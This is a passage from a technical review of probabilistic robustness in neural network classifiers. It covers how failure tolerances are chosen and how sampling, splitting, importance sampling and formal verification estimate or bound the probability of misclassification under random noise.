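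Dong and colleagues describe how to derive a component's failure target from the system's. Analysts list the hazards, trace each to its causes, and draw a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure. They then divide the tolerable probability of system failure among the components. The system target may be based on what already exists. French railway law, for instance, requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and for autonomous systems the benchmark is often average human performance.

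The classifier's share of the budget is the probability that it misclassifies a random input. Dong and colleagues calculate this as the sum of local failure probabilities, each weighted by how often inputs from that region occur. In a two-dimensional synthetic example, the result was 0.30% when all regions were weighted equally and 0.49% when they were weighted by estimated frequency. This probability is also an average with no threshold. Neither team derives a per-input tolerance from a system budget, and the bound above is the simplest way to add one.

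The units of a tolerance can also mislead. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that aircraft safety targets are stated per flight hour, and that safety engineering and machine learning often define the same probabilistic terms differently. A classifier that labels ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. To average one error in 1,000 hours, it needs a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per image. With a failure probability of 0.01, it would average 360 errors an hour (own calculation). Most of those errors may be harmless if the system reacts only to several wrong labels in a row, but this again depends on the noise being drawn independently for each frame.

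### What a tolerance of 1% leaves open

The tolerance ρ is a fraction of the probability under r, so it limits the failure rate in service only if r matches the disturbances that occur there. Some mismatches have little effect. If 99% of disturbances follow r and 1% are of an untested kind, an input that meets ρ = 0.01 fails at most 1.99% of the time.

A small systematic shift in the noise can raise the failure probability far more. In the flat-boundary model of a CIFAR-10 image with equal weights on all channels, an input with a 1% failure probability lies only 0.19 of a brightness step per channel from its nearest error. If the real noise has the same shape as r but a constant offset of that size in the harmful direction, the failure probability rises to 50% (own calculation), even though the offset is too small to see in the images.

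The tolerance ρ also does not limit what an attacker can do, even one with no skill. If an input has a failure probability of 0.01, an attacker who draws perturbations from r has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of succeeding within 300 tries. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, the same chance takes about three million tries, which an automated attack may well be able to make. The attacker can also start from an image that fails the test. If its failure probability is 0.6, four tries give at least a 95% chance of success (own calculation).

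An attacker who finds one error can also save the altered image and reuse it, because a classifier without internal randomness always gives the same image the same wrong label. If an operator limits each user to q queries, an attacker who samples perturbations at random has at most a qρ chance of finding an error on an image that passes. The limit doesn't protect against an attacker who searches for errors on a private copy of the network or follows its gradients.

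### How researchers have set it

Robey and colleagues report ProbAcc at tolerances of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, under uniform noise and with 100 draws per image. They don't derive these values from an application. They say they chose ρ by cross-validation, which means keeping the setting that scores best on held-out data, but they are referring to the ρ in their training objective. They tried eight values for it, from 0.01 to 4, and found that larger values tended to give higher ProbAcc, possibly because training was unstable at small ones. A network may have one ρ in training and another in testing, so a reader needs to know which one a paper means. Cross-validation is a sensible way to choose the training ρ, but it can't determine how much risk is acceptable.

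Huang and colleagues let the user choose the tolerance and suggest basing it on the safety requirements. Their experiments use values from 0.0001 to 0.8 to show how the method behaves, and none of these values comes from a safety requirement.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* comes closer to a real use but sets no tolerance. The study trained two networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on PathMNIST, a set of 107,180 images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, and measured their average accuracy under six kinds of corruption that poor focus or ageing equipment might cause. The last column below gives this report's own upper bound on the share of the images counted that can meet a tolerance of 1%. If the average accuracy is a, the bound is a/0.99.

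| Corruption | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Most images that could pass at ρ = 0.01 (ResNet-18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.20% | 40.74% | 40.6% |
| Defocus | 66.03% | 72.32% | 66.7% |
| Brightness, + | 62.84% | 67.91% | 63.5% |
| Brightness, − | 76.83% | 77.03% | 77.6% |
| Colour saturation | 77.03% | 76.89% | 77.8% |

The other two corruptions, pixelation and changes in tissue stain, were among the milder ones. Under each corruption in the table, at least 22% of the images would fail a 1% tolerance, and under motion blur at least 59% would. The larger network had higher clean accuracy, but it was barely better under motion blur and slightly worse under changed saturation.

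These results show why a tolerance should be quoted with its r, since one network's score ranges from 40% to 77% depending on the corruption. They don't give a failure rate for a clinic, because the study doesn't estimate how often slides arrive blurred or badly lit, or how severe those defects are. It also doesn't propose an error rate that pathologists could accept.

### Inputs randomised for privacy

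In one setting, local differential privacy, r is known exactly because people deliberately randomise their data before sending it to a service. A privacy parameter, here called κ, limits what the service can learn. Changing the true value can change the probability of any given output by a factor of at most e^κ. A smaller κ means more noise and more privacy.

*Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (Zheng and Hu, 2025) illustrates the effect with a classifier that takes a single number between 0 and 1. It assigns class 1 from 0.2 to 0.8 and class 2 elsewhere, and the true value is 0.5. The user adds Laplace noise with scale 1/κ; the density of this noise falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. The label does not change if the noise is at most 0.3 in size, so the failure probability is exactly e^(−0.3κ).

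At κ = 2, Laplace noise moves the value by more than 0.3 about 55% of the time. The piecewise mechanism, another standard method of randomisation, does so only about 15% of the time at the same κ. To meet ρ = 0.01 with Laplace noise, κ would have to be about 15.4, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of more than four million and so protects very little (own calculation). The tolerance can't be chosen from a failure budget alone here, because every reduction in ρ weakens privacy.

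For classifiers too complex to solve by hand, Zheng and Hu first look for a cube around the input in which at most 1% of points change the label, with 95% confidence. They then multiply 0.99 by the probability that the privacy noise stays inside the cube. The result closely matched direct simulation for a logistic regression on a patient record from a stroke data set, with noise on age and body mass index. The method becomes useless when many features are noisy. If each of 49 pixels stays in range with probability 0.45, the probability that all of them do is 10⁻¹⁷ (own calculation). Zheng and Hu acknowledge this weakness and reduce it by allowing each feature its own range.

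Even with r known, the calculation is inexact because Zheng and Hu test the 1% tolerance on points drawn uniformly from the cube, whereas Laplace noise is concentrated near the centre. In the one-dimensional example, the noise that stays in range is 1.33 times as dense at the centre as uniform noise would be (own calculation). The test therefore gives too little weight to errors near the centre and too much to errors near the edge. Most classifiers probably err near the edge, which would make the result conservative, but the product isn't a strict guarantee. Drawing noise from the privacy mechanism itself avoids the problem. Zheng and Hu do this as a check, with 2,000 draws for each value of κ, and their formula is mainly meant to avoid repeating those draws whenever κ changes.

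### When the definition is appropriate

The best argument for a tolerance is that the worst-case standard often gives the same result for almost every input. Huang and colleagues cite a finding that a well-trained ImageNet network had errors within 2/255 of more than 90% of its inputs. They also ran a formal verifier on a small CIFAR-10 network, and for most images it could prove safety only at radii below 2 brightness steps. At a radius of 18.49, 70% of images met ρ = 0.001. An engineer can compare that 70% with an error budget or with the system already in use, or add a backup for the images that fail.

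A stated risk can also become an excuse for not reducing it further. Kläs and colleagues therefore add to the numerical target a separate duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Under that rule, an operator who knows an easy way to remove errors should use it even if every input already meets ρ.

The most serious objection is that researchers often choose r for convenience. Dong and colleagues assume that inputs are uniformly distributed within each small region, note that others do the same, and would change the assumption if evidence supported doing so. But a safety claim should require evidence for the uniform distribution too.

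Wang and colleagues reply that an exact model of future disturbances is usually unattainable, and that r only needs to give weight to every disturbance of concern. Their experiments support this for training. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noise about three times too wide still averaged 88.1% under the narrower noise, against 92.4% for one trained on the right width. Training on noise that was too narrow caused a larger drop, with 76.0% against 89.9%. The argument is weaker for measurement, because a failure rate measured under a convenient r applies only to that r. A more cautious evaluator can test several plausible distributions and require a pass under each.

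Researchers also disagree about whether to use a threshold at all. Wang and colleagues imagine a hospital choosing between two networks that read scans. One is fully robust on 80% of scans, but random noise often fools it on the rest. They prefer the other, which withstands 95% of random perturbations overall. Suppose "often" means half the time and the second network's errors are spread evenly over all scans. The first network then errs on 10% of noisy scans and the second on 5%. With a threshold, however, the ranking depends on ρ. At ρ = 0.01 the first network scores 80% and the second zero, while at ρ = 0.05 the first still scores 80% and the second 100% (own calculation).

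The hospital would therefore pick the worse network if it copied the usual 1% from the literature. If it could accept an overall error rate of 5%, the budget formula would allow ρ = 0.05 with no failing scans, and the second network would meet that requirement.

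## Estimating the failure probability from samples

The failure budgets in the last section led to tolerances between 0.05 and about 3 × 10⁻⁸. To check a tolerance at a given input, an evaluator usually draws perturbations from r, runs the classifier on each and counts the errors. A tolerance of 1% takes a few hundred draws per input. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ takes millions, and for tolerances that small researchers have borrowed methods for simulating rare events.

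### Plain sampling at one input

An input with failure probability p produces n error-free draws in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is just under 5% for p = 0.01 and n = 299. If 299 draws produce no error, the evaluator can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.01, because an input with a higher failure probability would pass the test less than 5% of the time. At the same confidence level, a tolerance of ρ requires roughly 3/ρ error-free draws, or about three million for ρ = 10⁻⁶. The test needs more draws if it allows errors. At ρ = 0.01, it needs 473 draws if it allows one error and 628 if it allows two (own calculation).

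These numbers come from the exact binomial distribution. Several of the studies that Zhao tabulates use Hoeffding's inequality instead. With n draws, the estimate is then off by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²), so a precision of ±0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 draws. The number is this large because the inequality has to hold for every p, including p = 1/2, where the counts vary most. Near p = 0.01 they vary much less, so about 380 draws give the same precision (own calculation).

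When the failure probability p is small, though, the relative error matters more than the absolute error, since an estimate of 0.01 ± 0.01 is of little use. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the number of draws needed for a given relative error grows in proportion to 1/p. A standard error of one tenth of p takes about 10,000 draws at p = 0.01 and 100 million at p = 10⁻⁶ (own calculation).

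The binomial argument holds for any network, dimension and shape of error region. It needs only independent draws and a classifier that always gives the same input the same label. The second condition can fail in small ways. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether compiling a network to run faster changes its labels. For one compiled digit classifier, processing images singly instead of in batches of 256 changed 4 of 25,088 decisions. This difference hardly matters at ρ = 0.01, but at ρ = 10⁻⁴ the evaluator should test with the batch size that the deployed system will use.

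### What 100 draws can show

Robey and colleagues used 100 draws per image, so an image passes at ρ = 0.01 if the classifier gets at most one draw wrong. The table compares this rule with two others (own calculation).

| True failure probability | Passes with at most 1 error in 100 | Passes with at most 10 errors in 1,000 | Passes with no error in 299 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.5% | nearly 100% | 74% |
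| 0.005 | 91% | 99% | 22% |
| 0.01 | 74% | 58% | 5% |
| 0.02 | 40% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 0.03 | 19% | under 0.01% | 0.01% |

With 100 draws, an input whose true failure rate is three times the tolerance passes about 19% of the time, and an input exactly at the tolerance, which should pass, fails about 26% of the time. Li and colleagues note that a true failure rate of 1% produces no errors in 100 draws about 37% of the time. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 4.7% after one error in 100 draws and 3.0% after none (own calculation).

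These mistakes don't cancel out in ProbAcc, the share of inputs that pass. If 80% of a network's inputs have a failure probability of 0 and the other 20% have 0.02, its true ProbAcc(0.01) is 80%, but its measured score will average 88%. A second network with 82% of its inputs at 0 and the rest at 0.6 has a true score of 82% and will also measure 82%, so the test ranks the two networks in the wrong order (own calculation). Only more draws per image reduce this distortion, because each added test image brings the same chance of a mistake.

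The distortion is large only if many inputs have a failure probability close to the tolerance ρ. For the network that Robey and colleagues trained for probabilistic robustness, only about 2% of images passed at ρ = 0.05 but not at ρ = 0.01, so the published score is probably accurate to within one or two percentage points.

### From single inputs to a test set

The usual error bar on a ProbAcc score reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of test images. For a score of 88.55% on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.32 percentage points (own calculation). This excludes the distortion described above, which can be several times larger.

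Both uncertainties fit into one bound if the evaluator uses a strict test for each input. Let α be the highest probability with which an input above the tolerance can pass, which is 5% for 299 error-free draws. If a share q of all inputs truly meets the tolerance, the share s that passes the test in the long run is at most q + (1 − q)α. Hence

q ≥ (s − α)/(1 − α).

Suppose 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen images pass. A 95% lower confidence limit for s is 88.3%, and the formula then gives a lower limit of 87.7% for the true ProbAcc (own calculation). The evaluator doesn't have to correct for running 1,000 separate tests, because the claim is about the share of inputs, not any particular input. A list of the images that passed would need that correction, since some of them may have passed by luck.

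If the requirement is for a fixed test set, as in the earlier example sentence, the choice of images adds no uncertainty. With 9,000 passes among all 10,000 images, the 95% lower limit is then about 89.3% (own calculation).

The strict test also rejects inputs that should pass, including 26% of those with a failure probability of 0.001, a tenth of the tolerance. A test that makes 1,000 draws and allows four errors rejects only 0.4% of them and still accepts an input above the tolerance at most 3% of the time (own calculation). This test takes a million classifier calls for 1,000 images, and an evaluator who can run that many should prefer it.

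### Tests that stop early

Most inputs don't need all 299 draws, because a single error fails the input and the test can stop there. An input with a failure probability of 0.6 takes 1.7 draws on average, and one with a failure probability of 0.01 takes 95 (own calculation).

Deciding when to accept an input after looking at the results raises the risk of accepting one that fails too often. If an evaluator starts again with 299 fresh draws after each error, an input whose failure probability is just above the tolerance has about a 40% chance of at least one error-free run in ten attempts (own calculation). A sequential test avoids this problem by accounting in advance for every look at the data.

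*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) introduces PROVERO, a tool that decides whether the failure probability p is below a threshold θ or above θ + η, where η is a margin set by the user. It starts with tests that need few samples, such as whether p is far above the threshold. If the result is unclear, it halves the distance to the threshold and tests again. Each test gets an equal share of the permitted error probability δ, so the whole procedure errs with probability at most δ. With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, estimating p directly by a standard bound would take over 55 million samples. If p is 0.3, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples to decide that it is above the threshold.

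The saving shrinks when p is near the threshold. For VGG16, a large image network, the tool averaged about 658,000 draws per image at θ = η = 0.001. A single test based on exact binomial probabilities needs only about 32,000 draws to separate 0.001 from 0.002 with the same 1% error (own calculation).

The margin η also limits what a "yes" establishes, because PROVERO gives no guarantee when the failure probability is between θ and θ + η. Baluta and colleagues used θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001 in many of their tests, so a "yes" ruled out only failure probabilities above 0.0011, eleven times the nominal threshold.

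Li and colleagues closed this gap in 2026 with a test that updates a confidence interval for p as the draws come in. It accepts when the whole interval lies at or below θ, rejects when the whole interval lies above θ + η, and returns "none" if it reaches a preset limit first. The intervals are wide enough to stay valid however many times they are checked, so the test accepts an input with p above θ, even slightly, with probability at most δ. PROVERO, which gives a weaker guarantee, needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many draws in searches for the largest radius at which an input passed. When Li and colleagues compared compiled networks with the originals at θ = 0.001, the test accepted 817 of 840 cases, rejected 4 and returned "none" for 19. An evaluator who uses such a test for ProbAcc should count "none" as a failure, which can only lower the score.

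Sequential tests keep the main strength of plain sampling, which is that the guarantee holds wherever the errors are. They also still need many samples when ρ is small, because any test needs about 3/ρ draws to accept an input at 95% confidence, even if no perturbation causes an error.

Both groups also tested whether a sampled radius can replace an attack, and together their results suggest that it can't do so dependably on large images. For each image, Baluta and colleagues compared the largest radius at which PROVERO accepted θ = 0.001 with the smallest successful PGD perturbation. The correlation averaged 0.86 over their networks, with 25 images each, and was 0.79 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Li and colleagues, using a different attack and 100 images per network, found correlations of 0.85 to 0.93 for a small digit network but between −0.01 and 0.05 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

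### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues estimate tiny probabilities by breaking them into a product of larger ones. The method, adaptive multilevel splitting, needs a score that shows how close a perturbed input is to an error. They use the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one, so an error has a score of at least zero. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw N perturbations from r and compute their scores.
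2. Set the first level at the score that the top 10% reach. The probability of reaching it is about 0.1.
3. Discard the other 90% and refill the set to N by copying survivors at random.
4. Move each copy through M small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the ball or drops below the level. This Markov chain spreads the copies over the region above the level.
5. Set the next level at the top 10% of the new scores and repeat. Once the level would reach zero, take the share of samples that are errors and multiply it by 0.1 for each level passed.

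If the procedure passes five levels and 30% of the last set of samples are errors, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁶. If there are no errors, the levels keep rising forever, so Webb and colleagues stop the procedure and report zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

They first tested the method on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. An exact verifier had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 properties. Splitting found violations of all 172 and estimated a violation probability of zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ draws missed eight of the rarest violations and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting. The two estimates agreed where violations were common enough for plain sampling to be reliable.

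The method also matched plain sampling on single images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using a network of about two million parameters for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 images needed more steps per level than the MNIST ones to reach similar accuracy. These comparisons cover only probabilities large enough to estimate with billions of plain samples. For smaller probabilities, the evidence is that 30 repeated runs gave nearly identical estimates, but the runs would also agree if they all missed the same errors.

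Splitting needs fewer network evaluations than plain sampling only when the failure probability is very small. With the collision test's settings, N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, each level takes ten million evaluations. At p = 3 × 10⁻⁶, splitting takes 50 million evaluations, while plain sampling takes 33 million for a relative standard error of 10%. At p = 3 × 10⁻⁹, the figures are 80 million and 33 billion (own calculation).

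Its guarantee is also weaker. Any error it finds is real, but the method gives no upper confidence limit on the failure probability. Its estimate is unbiased if the Markov chain samples perfectly above each level, which a chain of finite length doesn't do.

The estimate can be far off when some errors lie in an isolated pocket. Suppose a pocket fills 10⁻⁵ of the ball, and the classifier is so confident all around it that the scores there don't reveal it. Errors along an ordinary boundary elsewhere fill another 10⁻⁹. About 90% of runs will start with none of their 10,000 samples in the pocket. Their samples will then move towards the ordinary boundary in steps too small to reach the pocket, and the runs will give an estimate of about 10⁻⁹, which is 10,000 times too low. The other runs will usually start with one sample in the pocket and give about 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high. The average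 over all runs is right, but no single run is close to it. Thirty runs would probably expose this pocket, but they would all miss one of size 10⁻⁷ about 97% of the time (own calculation). Plain sampling can miss the pocket too, but its upper limit of about 3/n stays valid when it does.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a different score. It trains an encoder to map images to points so that errors lie apart from correct answers, then scores each perturbed image by how close it is to known errors. On 100 MNIST images, the mean absolute error of its estimates was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of a conventional splitting method, whose estimates were on average more than twice the true probability. However, failures weren't rare in this experiment, with a true probability averaging 0.4%. *SCARCE* used about 700,000 network queries, apparently per image, and plain sampling with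 that many draws would have an average standard error below 0.0001 (own calculation). The experiment therefore doesn't show how *SCARCE* performs where plain sampling is too slow.

SCARCE comes with only a lower bound on the failure probability, so no estimate, however small, can prove that the probability is below ρ. If the sampling at each level isn't biased upwards, the estimate is at most 1/δ times the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, an estimate of 0.02 means, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at least 0.001.

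### Two particles instead of thousands

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turned splitting into a pass-or-fail test with a stated error rate. Its "last particle" method can work with as few as two samples, called particles. At each step, it removes the particle with the lower score, copies the other, and moves the copy at random while keeping its score above the removed one's. Each step cuts the remaining region's probability by a third on average. The input fails if both particles become errors within m steps and passes otherwise.

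Tit and colleagues choose m so that an input whose failure probability exceeds the tolerance ρ passes with probability at most α. Their choice relies on a theorem that the negative logarithms of the level probabilities would form a Poisson process, a standard model of random arrivals, if each new particle were a perfect, independent sample from above the current level. For ρ = 10⁻¹⁰ and α = 0.01, m is 64.

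The number of network calls therefore grows with log(1/ρ) instead of 1/ρ. At ρ = 10⁻⁶ and 95% confidence, fewer than 40 steps with 20 to 40 moves each are enough, so at most 1,600 calls replace three million. At ρ = 0.01 there is no saving, since about 15 steps already take 300 to 600 calls (own calculation). On ImageNet, with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵, the method averaged between 1,000 and 1,550 calls per image and passed 50% to 81% of images, depending on the network and radius. Two particles are enough to decide whether p is below ρ, but not to estimate p accurately. The estimate halves with every step, while the region shrinks by less than half on average, so at p = 10⁻¹⁰ the estimate would typically be several thousand times too low (own calculation).

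The guarantee about α holds only as the number of moves per step grows without limit, and one of the paper's experiments suggests that this matters. Tit and colleagues ran the test on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵⁰. An exact verifier refuted 112 of the network-property pairs, but the test passed nine of these, with the same verdicts in ten repeated runs. They conclude that the errors were rarer than the tolerance, but it seems more likely that the particles never reached an isolated error region. Errors that rare are hard to believe because these networks have only five inputs, and a region with 10⁻⁵⁰ of the volume of a five-dimensional box has an average width of 10⁻¹⁰ of the box's, far finer than single-precision numbers can resolve (own calculation).

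The 2021 method treats the network as a black box. Tit and colleagues suggest that using the network's gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, could speed up the moves. Zhao describes a 2023 estimator that does this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves particles along long paths bent by the gradient, and calls it highly efficient. The gradient helps particles reach higher scores, but it can't guide them to a pocket of failures if the surrounding scores don't rise towards it.

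### Importance sampling

Another approach is to draw perturbations from a new distribution under which errors are common, and weight each error by its density under r divided by its density under the new distribution. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of p(x) as long as every error has nonzero density under the new distribution.

For Gaussian noise, the standard choice is to centre the new distribution on the nearest error. Suppose the boundary is flat and p = 10⁻⁶. Half of the new draws are errors, and about 540 draws give a standard error of 10% of p. Plain sampling would need 100 million draws for the same precision (own calculation).

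The estimate can be too low if there is a second error region. Bai and colleagues consider two separate regions at nearly the same distance from the centre, with the new distribution aimed at only one. A draw will almost never land in the other, but if it does, its weight is enormous, so the true variance is very large even though the variance the evaluator measures is usually small. For example, if two flat boundaries lie on opposite sides of the input and the region beyond each has probability 10⁻⁶, draws aimed at one region land in the other about once in 10²¹ tries. The estimate settles at half the true value with a misleadingly small error bar (own calculation). If the missed region is the larger one, the estimate can be too low by any factor.

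Bai and colleagues deal with this by first searching for all the regions. An exact optimiser finds the nearest error, cuts away the half-space beyond it, and repeats the search in what remains until it finds no more errors. They then sample from a mixture distribution centred on these points. For Gaussian noise and networks built from linear pieces, they prove that the number of samples needed grows slowly as errors become rarer. However, the optimisation requires a lot of computation and becomes very hard for large networks, and they demonstrate the method on a classifier for a small public data set. An ordinary attack would need much less computation than the exact optimiser, but it would not guarantee that every region had been found.

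### Tolerances on other quantities

*Robustness Margin* (Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure, the robustness margin, that also includes a tolerance, but on inputs instead of perturbations. For each correctly classified input, an exact verifier finds the critical radius, the largest at which no perturbation causes an error. The margin is the radius that all but a share σ of inputs reach, for example 95% of them at σ = 0.05. It therefore summarizes adversarial robustness, which corresponds to ρ = 0 at each input.

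They offer two confidence intervals for the margin. One sorts the critical radii and reads off two of them, at positions that the binomial distribution determines. With 100 inputs and σ = 0.05, the 95% interval runs from the 2nd to the 11th smallest radius (own calculation). The other assumes that the radii follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal curve, and computes the interval from the mean and spread of the logarithms. (The printed formulas for these two quantities omit the logarithm.)

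On three MNIST networks, the sorting method needed at least 200 inputs to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, and the log-normal method needed about 100. Kielhöfer and colleagues found the sorting method unreliable below 20 inputs. But at σ = 0.05, its nominal 95% interval falls short of 95% confidence for any sample below 71 inputs, because all the sampled radii may lie above the margin. With 20 inputs the true confidence is about 63% (own calculation). The log-normal method avoids this only by assuming a shape for the distribution's lower tail, and a small sample has hardly any data there to check that assumption.

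The sorting method would work equally well if each input's critical radius were replaced by the largest radius at which the input meets a given ρ. This would give a radius with two specified tolerances, one for inputs and one for perturbations, without needing a verifier. The calculation would still have to account separately for sampling errors in the individual radii.

*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) also treats the network as a black box under random noise. Its measure suggests an upper limit, with high probability, on the mean squared error of the network's output. This suits a network that predicts a number, but a limit on mean squared error doesn't by itself show how often a classifier's label is wrong.

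## Proving a bound on the failure probability

A sampling test always leaves some chance that an input whose failure probability exceeds ρ will pass, and the number of draws it needs grows in proportion to 1/ρ. A verifier avoids both problems by using the network's weights to prove an upper limit on the local failure probability under the stated noise model r. But verifiers work only on networks far smaller than those that sampling can test, and their limits can be far above the true probability. Like a sampled estimate, a proved limit also depends on r, so it doesn't correct for a badly chosen noise model.

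### Two linear functions around the margin

PROVEN, the 2018 method of Weng and colleagues, starts from a tool of worst-case verification. For a rival class t, the margin g_t is the score of the predicted class minus the score of t, and the label survives a perturbation as long as every margin stays positive. A network alternates linear layers with simple non-linear functions such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the number z entering a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, the output lies between the lines 0 and (z + 1)/2. A verifier passes such pairs of lines through all the layers and obtains two linear functions that enclose the margin for every perturbation δ in the ε-ball:

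a·δ + m ≤ g_t(x + δ) ≤ b·δ + n.

Worst-case verification asks whether the lower function is positive everywhere in the ball. In the maximum norm its smallest value is m − ε‖a‖₁. Weng and colleagues instead treat δ as random. Since the margin is never below the lower function or above the upper one,

Pr[a·δ + m > 0] ≤ Pr[g_t(x + δ) > 0] ≤ Pr[b·δ + n > 0].

This is the paper's main theorem. It helps because the outer probabilities concern only weighted sums of the noise. If the noise in each channel is independent, symmetric and between −ε and ε, and m is positive, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of losing to class t to

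exp(−m² / (2ε²‖a‖₂²)).

Summing these bounds over all rival classes gives an upper bound on the local failure probability. With ten classes and a bound of 0.0001 for each of the nine rivals, the total is 0.0009 (own calculation). The margin is defined relative to the predicted class, so for a misclassified input the bound describes the stability of the prediction, not its correctness.

The formula takes no more computation for a tiny tolerance than for a large one, whereas a sampling test would need about 30 billion draws at ρ = 10⁻¹⁰. For a flat boundary, the radius that the formula certifies at ρ = 10⁻¹⁰ is still 45% of the radius at ρ = 0.01 (both figures are own calculations).

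The table gives results for ReLU networks, each averaged over ten test images. The percentages, which Weng and colleagues call "confidence", are guaranteed probabilities that the noise does not change the label.

| Network | Worst-case radius | Radius at 99.99% | Radius at 5% | Gain at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 0.0582 | 76% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 0.0130 | 34% |
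| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 0.00265 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 | 11% |

For the CIFAR-10 networks, the certified radius is almost the same whether the label must survive with probability 99.99% or 5%. The enclosing lines, rather than the tolerance, therefore limit the radius. They move apart as the radius grows, and more so in deeper networks, until the lower function is useless. For a linear classifier with equal weights on 3,072 channels, where the lines are exact, the same formula would give a 99.99% radius about 13 times the worst-case one (own calculation). On CIFAR-10, PROVEN increased the radius by at most 16%, and the certified radius was about a twelfth of the customary 8/255.

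Hoeffding's inequality loosens the bound further. Under uniform noise, it certifies a 1% tolerance only when the linear function's true failure probability is at most about 7 × 10⁻⁸. For uniform noise, the exponent in the bound can be three times as large, which would raise this threshold to about 0.1% (own calculation).

The paper's description of the noise is also confusing. It places the noise within the worst-case radius, where the worst-case certificate already guarantees every label. The reported gains are meaningful only if the noise fills the larger radius.

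PROVEN's results for Gaussian noise are approximations, not proofs, because its linear functions bound the margin only inside the ball, and Gaussian noise can fall outside it. Weng and colleagues rely on the rule that 99.7% of a normal distribution lies within three standard deviations, but that rule applies to a single channel. If the radius is three standard deviations and the noise is independent across channels, all 784 channels of an MNIST image stay within it only about 12% of the time, and all 3,072 channels of a CIFAR-10 image do so about once in 4,000 draws (own calculation).

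### Why exact answers are hard

Huang and colleagues proved that deciding exactly whether an input meets the tolerance, without relying on the loose lines, is PP-complete. PP is a class of problems about majorities. The standard example is to decide whether at least half of all true-or-false assignments to a logical formula's variables satisfy the formula. The formula "(A or B) and (not A or C)" has eight assignments, and exactly four satisfy it, so the answer is yes. With 300 variables there are 2³⁰⁰ assignments, and a single one can change the answer.

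Huang and colleagues translate such formulas into networks. A few ReLU neurons reproduce each "not" and each clause, so the network puts an input in one class if the matching assignment satisfies the formula and in the other if it doesn't. Deciding whether most assignments satisfy the formula then amounts to deciding whether the network is robust at ρ = 1/2. "Complete" means that the robustness problem is in PP and that every other problem in PP can be translated into it.

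The result rules out an exact algorithm that runs in polynomial time on every network, unless P = PP, which would also imply P = NP, but exact algorithms could still be fast on the networks people train. It also gives little reason to think approximation is hard, because the hard cases are those whose failure probability is extremely close to the tolerance. The sampling tests described earlier avoid those cases by leaving a margin between acceptance and rejection.

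Tolerating a few errors doesn't make verification easier in the worst case. Deciding whether a ball contains any error is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and PP, the class for the problem with a tolerance, includes all of NP. The tolerance does help an evaluator who accepts statistical answers, because random draws can estimate the proportion of errors but can't establish that there are none.

### Splitting the input space

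Branch and bound gets exact answers on small problems by dividing them. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, apply it to the set of possible inputs. Their tool, PV, proceeds as follows:

1. Start with one box that contains every input.
2. Bound the network's output over the box. If the output is acceptable throughout, add the box's probability to a "safe" total, and if it is unacceptable throughout, add it to an "unsafe" total.
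3. Otherwise, cut the box in two along one input variable and return both halves to the list.
4. Take the most probable undecided boxes next, and stop when the totals settle the question.

At any moment, the failure probability is at least the unsafe total and at most 1 minus the safe total. Both bounds hold with certainty, not just with high probability, except that Boetius and colleagues don't account for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

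They tested PV on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. For one of these, they bounded the share of a large input region that violates a safety property between 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds, and between 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. An exact counting tool had needed almost nine hours to find the true value, 1.43%. Testing a million random inputs would take seconds on a network this small and would estimate the share to within about 0.02 percentage points at 95% confidence (own calculation). PV's bounds after an hour are wider than this, but they are certain to contain the true value.

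The number of inputs limits PV more than the size of the network. On census data, PV checked a fairness property with up to seven input variables in under 30 minutes but ran for over an hour with eight. Widening one network to 10,000 neurons hardly changed the running time, though the extra neurons probably didn't make its decision boundary more complicated. For an image with 3,072 inputs, splitting the range of each input once would create about 10⁹²⁵ boxes (own calculation).

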